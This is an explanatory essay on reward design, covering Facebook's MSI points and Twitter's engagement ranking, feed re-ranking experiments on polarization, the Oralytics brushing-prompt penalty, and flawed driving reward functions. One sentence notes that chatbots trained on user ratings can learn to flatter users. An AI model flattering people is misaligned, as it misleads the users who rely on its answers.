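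For each user and each candidate post, the program estimates the probability of several kinds of engagement. Twitter's program predicted ten kinds in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Staff give each kind a weight, and the post's score is the weighted sum:

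score = w_like × P(like) + w_comment × P(comment) + w_share × P(share) + …

Suppose a user might see her cousin's wedding photo or a post attacking a political party. She has a 30% chance of liking the photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For the political post, both chances are 5%. If a like is worth 1 point and a comment 5, the photo comes first:

photo = 0.30 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.35

political post = 0.05 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.30

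If staff raise the weight of a comment to 30, the order reverses:

photo = 0.30 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.60

political post = 0.05 + 30 × 0.05 = 1.55

The switch happens at a weight of 6.25. The formula also scores congratulations and abuse the same, unless staff add a term that separates them.

Staff can check the probabilities by seeing whether the user comments, but they can't check the weights this way. Instead, they try new weights on a random group of users and see whether those users return more often, which tests the weights against a business result. Real scores have many more terms than this example. According to leaked documents summarized in *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook's program used more than 10,000 variables, and the average post scored a few hundred points, while some could score a billion.

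### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" buttons alongside "like" in 2016. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports from internal documents that, from 2017, Facebook's ranking treated each of the new reactions as worth five likes. The company took these reactions as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021), a journalism site at Harvard.

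In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a larger change, in which the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family over professionally made articles and videos. He cited research in which passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes another motive that the company publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook devised the MSI metric quickly in December 2017, according to documents described by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster.

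Staff measured the success of the change with a points system.

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

They multiplied these points by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Hagey and Horwitz mention no factor for whether the exchange was friendly.

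The change achieved some of what the company wanted. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

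The new weights also changed what people posted. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to produce more of them. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Unlike the pilots whom ACAS X encounters, publishers and parties had a reason to study the weights and adapt to them.

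Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had an interest in blaming Facebook, and the parties had an interest in blaming someone else for their own negative campaigning. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence, and the clashes alone could explain the rise.

Facebook's own tests are more persuasive because they changed one part of the ranking. The "downstream MSI" term raised a post's score if the program predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Reducing this term for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the reduction for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. She reported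 that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then, Facebook treated a drop in MSI points as a loss in itself, although the points were supposed to measure something else.

In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. He added that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that a Facebook team worked to limit the damage. A company spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair point about political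 division in general, but it doesn't address the staff's narrower finding that the new weights favoured angry and misleading posts.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking from outside the company in a study published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it, without knowing which list it came from.

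Comparing against the chronological list controls for whom people choose to follow. If a user follows only angry commentators, both lists will contain angry posts, so a difference between the lists comes from the ranking. The table gives some of these differences in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings vary.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with chronological order |
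|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| How readers felt about the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 SD |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

The last two rows show that engagement and stated preference diverged only for political tweets. Twitter's ranking chose political tweets that were angrier and that users wanted less. Across all subjects, however, users slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking selected, so Milli and colleagues' conclusion that it "does not cater to users' stated preferences" is too strong as a description of the whole feed.

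The result on anger has some independent support from *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), which also found that the ranking amplified emotional and toxic tweets. The effect on readers' feelings is less certain, because Milli and colleagues measured it immediately after each tweet and it may not last. The users they studied were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and more of them were Democrats.

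In a more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) attribute the mismatch to engagement itself. They labelled the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and compared them with the values the users said they held.

### Asking users what they want

One remedy is to reward what users say they want. A company can ask some users whether a post was worth seeing, train a model to predict the answer for every other user and post, and add this prediction to the score with its own weight. Facebook has asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world.

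The main practical problem is that few people answer surveys. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a six-month experiment on several platforms, recorded 84 million engagement actions but received only 3,739 responses to its final survey, even though the participants had agreed to take part. A model trained on so few answers has to extrapolate to most users and most kinds of post.

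The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a platform's users are enthusiasts, 80% of whom like the feed, and the other half are casual visitors, 40% of whom like it. The true approval rate is 60%. If 10% of the enthusiasts answer the survey but only 2% of the casual visitors do, the survey shows 73%. A company that trained its ranking on these answers would mostly learn what enthusiasts like.

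Even if everyone answers honestly, ranking posts by what users say they want can favour their own political side. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user said they had wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the list contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. Chatbots trained on users' ratings have a similar weakness, since they can learn to flatter users.

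Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the less hostile tweet first when a user had wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. Ties were common because users could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", so the rule could change the order of many tweets. The test had only 20 tweets to choose from, and Twitter had already selected about half of them for engagement. A real platform might find plenty of civil tweets from the other side that its users would welcome.

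### Turning a questionnaire into a score

The tie-break needs some way to recognise hostility. Social scientists have spent decades writing questionnaires about such attitudes, and Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, proposed using them to build a reward. They started with eight measures that political scientists had combined in a study of 32,059 people:

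- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have friends in the other party
- biased judgement of politically charged facts.

The original questions measure people's attitudes, so Jia and colleagues rewrote them as instructions for judging posts. A rater gives each post 1, 2 or 3 for how strongly it would promote each attitude in its readers. For dislike of the other party, the rater looks for name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post scores 1 if it has neither, 2 if it has one and 3 if it has both. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24, and the feed puts posts with high totals lower down.

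Two of the researchers rated 405 political posts from Facebook. Their agreement was 0.895 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Jia and colleagues then gave the same instructions to the language model GPT-4, using about half of the posts to refine the wording and the other half to test it. GPT-4's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals, so it put the posts in a broadly similar order.

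These checks show that different raters can apply the instructions consistently, but not that a post with a high total makes its readers more hostile or that the eight ratings deserve equal weight. A post that strongly supports political violence but shows none of the other attitudes scores 3 + 7 × 1 = 10. A post that shows four of the milder attitudes to some degree scores 4 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 12, so the feed places it below the call for violence. Real calls for violence usually involve other attitudes on the list, which would reduce the problem, but adding the ratings equally is still a choice of weights.

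Jia and colleagues tested the effect on readers with a mock feed. They randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to seven conditions, and asked those who saw a feed to read 60 posts. People whose feed put high-scoring posts at the bottom felt less hostile to the other party than people whose feed ranked posts by engagement, by 0.25 standard deviations. With a difference of this size, a random person from the first group would be less hostile than a random person from the second about 57% of the time. Replacing high-scoring posts reduced hostility by 0.20 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 558 people, using GPT-4's scores instead of human scores produced the same reduction of 0.25. Neither lowering nor replacing the posts reduced engagement or made people rate the feed worse.

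People spent an average of seven minutes reading a feed made up entirely of political posts, then immediately answered questions. An ordinary feed has less politics, and people read it among everything else they do in a day.

### Re-ranking real feeds

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues applied this approach to people's own feeds on X, without the company's help. Their browser extension intercepted each feed and sent it to a language model, which counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed. They classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. In the three days before any change to the feeds, about 11% of all the posts participants saw were hostile by this definition.

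*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the design most fully. The team ran two experiments side by side during the 2024 US election campaign. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the reader's politics. The changes lasted a week, and each experiment had a control group whose feeds were unchanged.

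The day after, participants rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (95% interval) | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while reading, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
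| Sadness while reading, out of 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Each interval for warmth only just excludes zero, but the two experiments used different people, and warmth changed in opposite directions, as predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, the chance of two results at least this large in the predicted directions would be about 1 in 3,000. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the usual growth in hostility between American parties. This comparison conveys the size of the changes but could mislead, because they measured warmth only a day after the feeds returned to normal and don't know how long the changes lasted.

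The effects also weren't proportional to the change in exposure. Removing nearly all hostile posts warmed people's feelings about as much as a 23% increase cooled them. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain this. Or the inserted posts may have had an unusually strong effect because each one agreed with the reader's politics.

The earlier version of the paper reported no significant effect on engagement. The published version gives less support to the idea that platforms could make this change without users becoming less active. According to ScienceBlog, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they engaged slightly more often with the posts they did see.

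### Rewarding posts that appeal to both sides

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to groups who usually disagree, instead of demoting hostile posts. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approve of one post, and 60% of each party approve of another. If the parties are equal in size, the first post has the higher average approval, at 65% against 60%. But if the feed ranks posts by the lower of the two parties' approval rates, the second post comes first, at 60% against 40%. This is like the egalitarian rule for combining requests about health calls.

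Stray and colleagues tested five designs on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They chose three through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. A browser extension applied them to the desktop feeds of people in the United States from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group with unchanged feeds.

- Uprank Bridging raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, as judged by Google's Perspective software.
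- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also lowered posts with insults, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to value.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, a liberal figure takes a typically conservative position.
- Add News inserted articles from 95 credible news sources with varied politics.

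Taken together, the five designs reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it usually grows in two and a half years. The effect is small, and the evidence for it is moderate. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and the result for hostility was significant only at the 0.05 level. If none of the ten had really changed and all were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes chance a less likely explanation.

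The gap shrank partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Whether this is an improvement is debatable, but it counts in the index as much as feeling warmer towards the other party. The designs had no significant effect on support for political violence or on empathy between the parties, which are closer to the harms that make hostility a concern. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

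The results give weak support at best to bridging itself. Add News (0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042) were the only designs with significant individual effects. Add News has little to do with bridging, and the other design also downranks hostile posts. Neither Diverse Approval, which is closest to the example above, nor Uprank Bridging alone had a significant effect on hostility. However, all five estimated effects were in the same direction, and the differences between them may be due to chance.

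The team announced these results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. On average, people spent 0.32 minutes a day longer on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit. The title is therefore accurate only for X, although the losses on the other two are small and a company might accept them. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both designs added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced some posts that users valued.

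The experiment might underestimate what a platform could achieve, because the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their reading, and couldn't change what anyone wrote. If a platform rewarded constructive posts, publishers and politicians might write more of them, just as they wrote more attacks after Facebook's change in 2018. But they might also learn to write posts that a language model misclassifies as constructive, which they had no reason to do for an experiment with a few thousand readers.

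### Who may set such a reward

Facebook's engineers chose weights for comments and shares, while the designers of these newer feeds choose posts partly for their effect on how citizens feel about each other. Critics can object that nobody gave researchers or companies the authority to do this. In the X experiments, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience. This helped the research, because people who can't tell what has changed can't adjust their answers accordingly. But it also means a company could shift millions of people's political feelings without their knowledge. The participants had consented to an experiment, but most users of a platform would receive the new feed without being asked.

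Reducing hostility is also not always an improvement. If one party's leaders refuse to accept an election result, the other party's supporters may have good reason to feel colder towards them, and a feeling thermometer can't distinguish justified anger from prejudice. Some people also distrust the designers' motives. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was "a cover word" for reducing the reach of conservative and pro-Trump videos.

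Jia and colleagues reply that feeds already embed values. A feed ranked by engagement prioritises the user's attention, and the company rarely states this as a value or lets anyone adjust it. They are right that some choice is unavoidable, since even chronological order favours people who post often, but that doesn't make every choice equally legitimate. A user can see how a chronological feed works and predict what it will show her, but she can't do this with a feed that a language model ranks by eight political attitudes.

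Another defence is that the designs treat both parties alike. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between their effects on Democrats and on Republicans. But the overall effects were close to the smallest the experiments could detect, and only a third of the participants were Republican, so the experiments could easily have missed a difference. Equal effects on readers also wouldn't show that the language model judges the two parties' posts by the same standard. A better check would be to have raters from both parties judge the same posts and compare their answers with the model's. The human ratings Jia and colleagues used came from two members of their own team.

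Jia and colleagues also found that people didn't see the re-ranked feeds as a threat to free speech. This is somewhat reassuring, but readers can't easily object that a post is missing if they never saw it.

Stray and colleagues say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to remove it or enforce agreement, and that they relied on existing measures of hostility, empathy and support for violence. Bridging does not fully meet the objection, because designers still have to choose which groups count as sides. Approval from both sides then decides which posts rise, but a ranking by party does not address divisions by religion or region. In Diverse Approval, a language model guessed what average Democrats and Republicans would approve of, so citizens had no say in the ranking.

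Platforms could instead let users choose how their feeds are ranked. Jia and colleagues want the values in a feed to be explicit and adjustable, and suggest the public could help select them. Browser extensions could eventually let people pick a ranking even if the platform doesn't give them a choice. A setting that users turn on themselves would meet the objection about consent. But it would probably reduce hostility less than one applied to everyone, because the people who most enjoy attacks on the other party have the least reason to turn it on.

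## Timing phone prompts for tooth-brushing

Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. An electric toothbrush records how each person brushes, and twice a day a program decides whether to send a message that encourages brushing. The message may tell patients they have won a gift for themselves or a favourite charity, or give feedback on their recent brushing.

ARMMAN has staff for only so many calls a week, but an app's messages cost almost nothing, so the limit is how many a patient will put up with. People who get too many prompts may become annoyed or stop noticing them, so a prompt that improves tonight's brushing can make next week's prompts less effective. When researchers from Harvard, the University of Michigan and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) designed Oralytics, they had no measurements of this delayed harm, so they put their own estimate of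 it into the reward as a penalty.

### A penalty for prompting too often

The program is a contextual bandit. It learns which action brings the higher immediate reward in each situation and ignores the action's effect on later situations. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) chose this over a full Markov decision process because each patient would supply only 140 noisy observations, too few to learn how prompts change later behaviour. They also wanted an algorithm simple enough to run reliably, because they couldn't easily change it once a clinical trial had started.

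A plain bandit would favour a prompt whenever it expected any immediate benefit. The reward discourages this:

R = Q − C

Q = min(B − P, 180)

If the program sends no prompt, C is 0. If it sends one, then

C = ξ₁ × [B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [Ā > 0.8]

- B is the brushing time in seconds, and P is the number of seconds spent pressing too hard.
- Q is the brushing quality, capped at 180 to avoid rewarding excessive brushing.
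- B̄ is the patient's average brushing quality over the last 14 decision times, which cover a week.
- Ā is the share of those 14 times at which the program sent a prompt.
- Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is false.
- ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the sizes of the penalties, in seconds of brushing. The team provisionally set both to 100.

Both averages give more weight to recent events, so the latest decision time counts about 2.6 times as much as the oldest. The median brushing time in an earlier study was 111 seconds, with sessions over 120 seconds counted as 120. The team chose 0.5 and 0.8 by judgement. They believed that people who already brush well lose patience with prompts sooner, so the penalty for these people starts at a lower rate of prompting.

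Suppose Rosa and Daniel each received a prompt at the last seven decision times and none at the seven before those. Ā is then 0.63 for both. Rosa's average brushing quality is 120 and Daniel's is 60. Each now receives another prompt and brushes for 130 seconds, pressing too hard for 10 of them, so Q is 120.

Rosa: R = 120 − 100 = 20

Daniel: R = 120 − 0 = 120

After ten prompts in a row, Ā would be above 0.8. The next prompt would then lower the reward by 100 points for Daniel and 200 for Rosa.

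The penalty replaces a calculation that the bandit can't do. A planner with a full model would send a prompt if the expected gain in brushing now exceeded the expected loss in later brushing. The bandit is instead designed to send one if the expected gain now exceeds the penalty, C. A penalty of 100 seconds would almost rule out prompts, because patients in the later trial averaged about 70 seconds a session, counting missed sessions as zero, and a prompt could rarely be expected to add 100.

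The ban is less sharp in practice than in the formula. The program fits a linear model to past rewards instead of looking up C before it decides. A linear model can't reproduce a sudden jump at 0.5, so it spreads the penalty into a gradual slope that also discourages some prompts below the threshold. The program also keeps the probability of a prompt away from 0 and 1 so that researchers can later compare brushing with and without prompts.

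Trella and colleagues use R only to train the program and judge the results by Q. Keeping the two separate is a sensible precaution, since Facebook's staff ended up treating a fall in their MSI points as a loss in itself.

### A test bed with no data on prompts

To choose ξ₁ and ξ₂, the team needed simulated patients. They had data from two earlier toothbrush studies, ROBAS 2 with 32 people and ROBAS 3 with 13, but nobody in either study had received prompts. ROBAS 2 supplied the program's starting beliefs. ROBAS 3, whose toothbrushes also measured pressure, supplied the simulator, which the team built in three layers:

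1. Ordinary brushing. The 13 people in ROBAS 3 missed 48% of their sessions. For each person, a model first draws whether they brush at all and then draws the quality.
2. The effect of a prompt. The team assumed that it was about as large, on average, as the effects of ordinary factors such as the time of day. A prompt could never make that session's brushing worse.
3. Burden. If a patient met either condition in the penalty, the effect of later prompts shrank to 80%, 50% or 0% of its size, depending on the version of the simulator. A week later the simulator checked again, and either shrank the effect further or restored it.

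The assumed effect of a prompt is large. With the team's average values, a person who would miss 48% of sessions on a typical weekday morning halfway through the study would miss about 31% if prompted, and the quality of the other sessions would rise by 25%. Together these changes would increase total brushing by about two-thirds.

For each pair of penalties, the team simulated 100 trials of 72 patients, drawn with replacement from the 13 real ones. They compared the pairs by average total brushing quality and by the total for a patient at the 25th percentile, to check that the program also worked for people who brush badly. Having no penalty gave the worst result on both measures in all three versions of the simulator.

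The best penalties varied a lot, however. Higher penalties did better when frequent prompting made later prompts useless, but when it weakened them only slightly, the best value of ξ₁ was 0 because the extra prompts did more good than harm. The best ξ₁ was also 0 for patients at the 25th percentile, who rarely brushed well enough to incur that penalty. The team chose 100 for both penalties as a compromise and planned to reconsider as more data came in.

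These simulations give little support to the penalty. All three versions assume that frequent prompts do harm, so none shows how much the penalty would worsen results if patients didn't mind them. The harm also begins at exactly the thresholds that trigger the penalty. As with GAC's simulated users, the designers' assumptions shape both the reward and the simulation used to test it. The simulations can help set the size of the penalty if the thresholds are right, but they include no patients who tire of prompts at a rate of 0.3.

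### The clinical trial

The team tested Oralytics on 79 patients from UCLA's dental clinics between September 2023 and July 2024, each for 70 days. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses 72 of them, because a technical fault spoiled the data from the other seven. The trial was micro-randomised, which means that at every decision time the program set the probability of a prompt and chance decided whether the patient got one. The program updated its estimates every Sunday, using pooled data from all patients. In simulations based on the trial, pooling produced an average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds, against 69.4 when the program learned about each patient separately. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worth it, but a difference of 0.3 seconds hardly matters.

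The service that chose the prompts went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 or 24 patients. The program prepared 70 days of decisions every morning, so the app could keep using the last schedule it had downloaded. But it downloaded a new schedule only when the patient opened the app. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain that each decision more than two weeks ahead in a schedule had a 50% chance of being a prompt. So patients who grew tired of the prompts and stopped opening the app would eventually get them at random, and the penalty would no longer protect them, though staff checked every day for patients receiving too many or too few prompts.

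### Did the program learn?

By the end of the trial, the program estimated that prompts helped in some situations and not in others. This pattern can arise by chance, because the program chooses prompts partly at random and learns from noisy results. Trella and colleagues checked for this with a resampling analysis. They fitted a model of each patient to the trial data, altered the models so that prompts had no effect in one situation, and simulated the whole trial 500 times with the altered models. If the real program's estimates for that situation were far from the simulated ones, chance was an unlikely explanation.

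They did this for 16 situations and highlighted three.

| Time of day | Recent brushing quality | Recent rate of prompts | Opened the app the day before | Program's estimate | Explained by chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Prompt helps | Unlikely |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Prompt doesn't help | Unlikely |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Prompt helps | Likely |

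This is reasonable evidence that the program detected something real in at least two situations, although Trella and colleagues judged it by comparing plots and looked at 16 situations. It doesn't show what the program detected. The estimates concern R, which includes the penalty, so an estimate can be negative even if prompts improve brushing. Prompts can't make the simulated patients brush worse, so if the real estimates fell below the simulated ones, some prompts may have done immediate harm, or the simulator may be wrong in some other way.

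The analysis also doesn't confirm the theory of burden. The evening patients in the table had received fewer prompts than the others, but they also differ from every other group in time of day. Most importantly, a program can learn correctly without helping anyone much, and the analysis doesn't compare patients' brushing with how they would have brushed without Oralytics.

Many of the prompts also came too late. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,808 half-days in which a patient both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the patient had brushed before the prompt arrived. The app timed its prompts by the usual brushing times that patients gave at the start, and never updated those times. Trella and colleagues say the app sent prompts an hour before those times, while Gullapalli and colleagues say it sent them at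 those times. A prompt that arrives after brushing can't improve that session, but it can still annoy the patient, and it counts towards the penalty.

The trial's main question was whether a prompt improves the brushing that follows. Trella and colleagues left that analysis for later, and no answer seems to have been published yet. Two years after the trial ended, Gullapalli and colleagues reported results only on timing.

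### Healthy teeth and tired patients

Regular brushing prevents dental disease, so brushing quality is a sensible surrogate outcome. But Q differs from what dentists recommend. According to Veeva's *Micro Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, a copy of the trial's public registration, the ideal is two sessions a day, two minutes each, covering all four quadrants of the mouth. Q leaves out the quadrants because the toothbrush recorded them in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot. Someone who spends three minutes on the front teeth therefore scores 180, more than the 120 scored by someone who brushes every tooth properly for two minutes. A day with one three-minute session and one missed session scores the same as a day with two 90-second sessions.

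An early version of the trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, lists brushing as the main outcome and app use as the secondary one. It doesn't include a dental examination, and 70 days would probably be too short for one to show a difference in tooth decay.

The registration doesn't list any measure of how burdened patients felt, either. The team could have asked patients whether the prompts annoyed them and compared the answers with Ā, but none of its accounts of the reward or the trial describes such a check. The trial's data do allow an indirect test. Because the trial randomized each prompt, the team could compare the effect of prompts on patients who had recently received many and on those who had received few. This would show whether prompts become less effective and roughly how fast, which the designers had to guess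 in 2022.

Even that test would miss annoyance that doesn't reduce brushing, because the team chose the penalty's size by its effect on total brushing. A patient who hates the messages but keeps brushing counts as a success by this standard. If the designers also wanted to spare patients irritation for its own sake, the reward function needed a separate term for it, and someone would have had to ask patients how much brushing they would give up to avoid the irritation in order to set that term's weight.

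A larger trial is now under way. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 planned participants, including a control group that gets the toothbrush and app but no coaching. The main outcome is again brushing over 19 weeks, according to MedPath. The app now predicts when each person will brush and sends the prompt somewhat before then, and earlier still when the prediction is less certain. Among the first 20 people to finish, 58.8% of brushing sessions fell within three hours after the scheduled time for a prompt. The figure would have been 48.8% if the app had used the times people gave at the start.

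According to MedPath's summary, reinforcement learning adjusts how often the prompts go out, but Gullapalli and colleagues, who describe the system in more detail, say that the app sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5. At that rate, Ā would be above 0.5 about half the time, so the old reward would have penalised many of the prompts sent to people who brush well. The new trial can show whether the coaching as a whole improves brushing, but not whether the penalty was worth having.

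## Scoring the behaviour of self-driving cars

The Oralytics team needed a trial to learn whether their penalty was worthwhile. The designer of a self-driving car can find some mistakes in a reward function much earlier, by calculating by hand what it would give a few simple trips. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for other researchers' published reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Most of the functions they could score gave a higher reward to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that never left its parking space.

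A good drive makes progress, obeys the law, avoids collisions, saves fuel and doesn't frighten the passenger. Cyclists, regulators and the car's manufacturer would weigh these differently. Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a reward function for driving serves all these groups, so they looked for errors that anyone would recognise.

In "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving", Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning. They examined ten of them closely, writing to the researchers for missing details, and applied eight checks to the reward functions.

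| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe hints | The reward includes hints on how to drive, with no safeguard against side effects | 13 of 19 included hints; none of the 8 of these examined closely described a safeguard |
| 2. Order of preference | A trip that people agree is worse gets a higher score | 7 of 9 failed |
| 3. Risk | The reward favours driving at crash rates people would reject | 9 of 9 failed |
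| 4. Loopholes | Trained cars score well through unwanted behaviour | No count |
| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something people care about | No count |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved well | 8 of the 8 whose designers described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as when a trip ends | 9 of 10 |

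Failing any of the first four checks means something is wrong with the reward, while failing the others is only a warning. Checks 2 and 3 cover nine papers because the cars in the tenth paper's simulation couldn't collide with anything. One of the nine was about a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

### Crashing compared with staying parked

One of the seven rewards that failed the second check came with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers used. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car is entirely in the opposite lane. If a collision destroys the car, it subtracts 0.00002 points, equivalent to 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that completes a 1 km trip and ends at 60 km/h scores 1,003. A car that swerves into the other lane and crashes halfway scores 500 +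 3 − 2, or 501, and a parked car scores 0.

Knox and colleagues made similar calculations for the other papers. These are five of the nine.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town streets, with a separate program planning each manoeuvre | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
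| A left turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| A crowd of pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The first three rewards score the crash higher than staying parked. At the roundabout, the car loses 10 points for a collision and regains them in about a fifth of a second of driving. In the third task, it loses 50 points for either a collision or running out of time. For the crowd, the paper reports a crash score of −515.71, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the paper's later results.

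These scores rely on assumed speeds, trip lengths and time limits where the papers didn't give them. The gaps in the first three rows are so wide that other reasonable assumptions would be unlikely to reverse them.

### How much risk is too much

The last two rewards in the table put the three trips in the right order, but they still fail the third check. Suppose completing a trip earns 1 point, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs c points. If the probability of a crash is q, the expected reward for setting off is

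(1 − q) × 1 − q × c

The expected reward for setting off equals 0, the score for staying parked, when the probability of a crash, q, is 1 / (1 + c), where c is the penalty for a crash relative to a reward of 1 for a safe trip. If c is 10, this indifference point is 1/11, or about 9%. The reward therefore favours setting off whenever the chance of a crash is below 9%, although no sensible driver would start a trip with an 8% chance of crashing.

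Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance. At the indifference point, the car completes c trips for every crash, and they count the trip with the crash as half a trip.

distance per crash = (c + 0.5) × length of a trip

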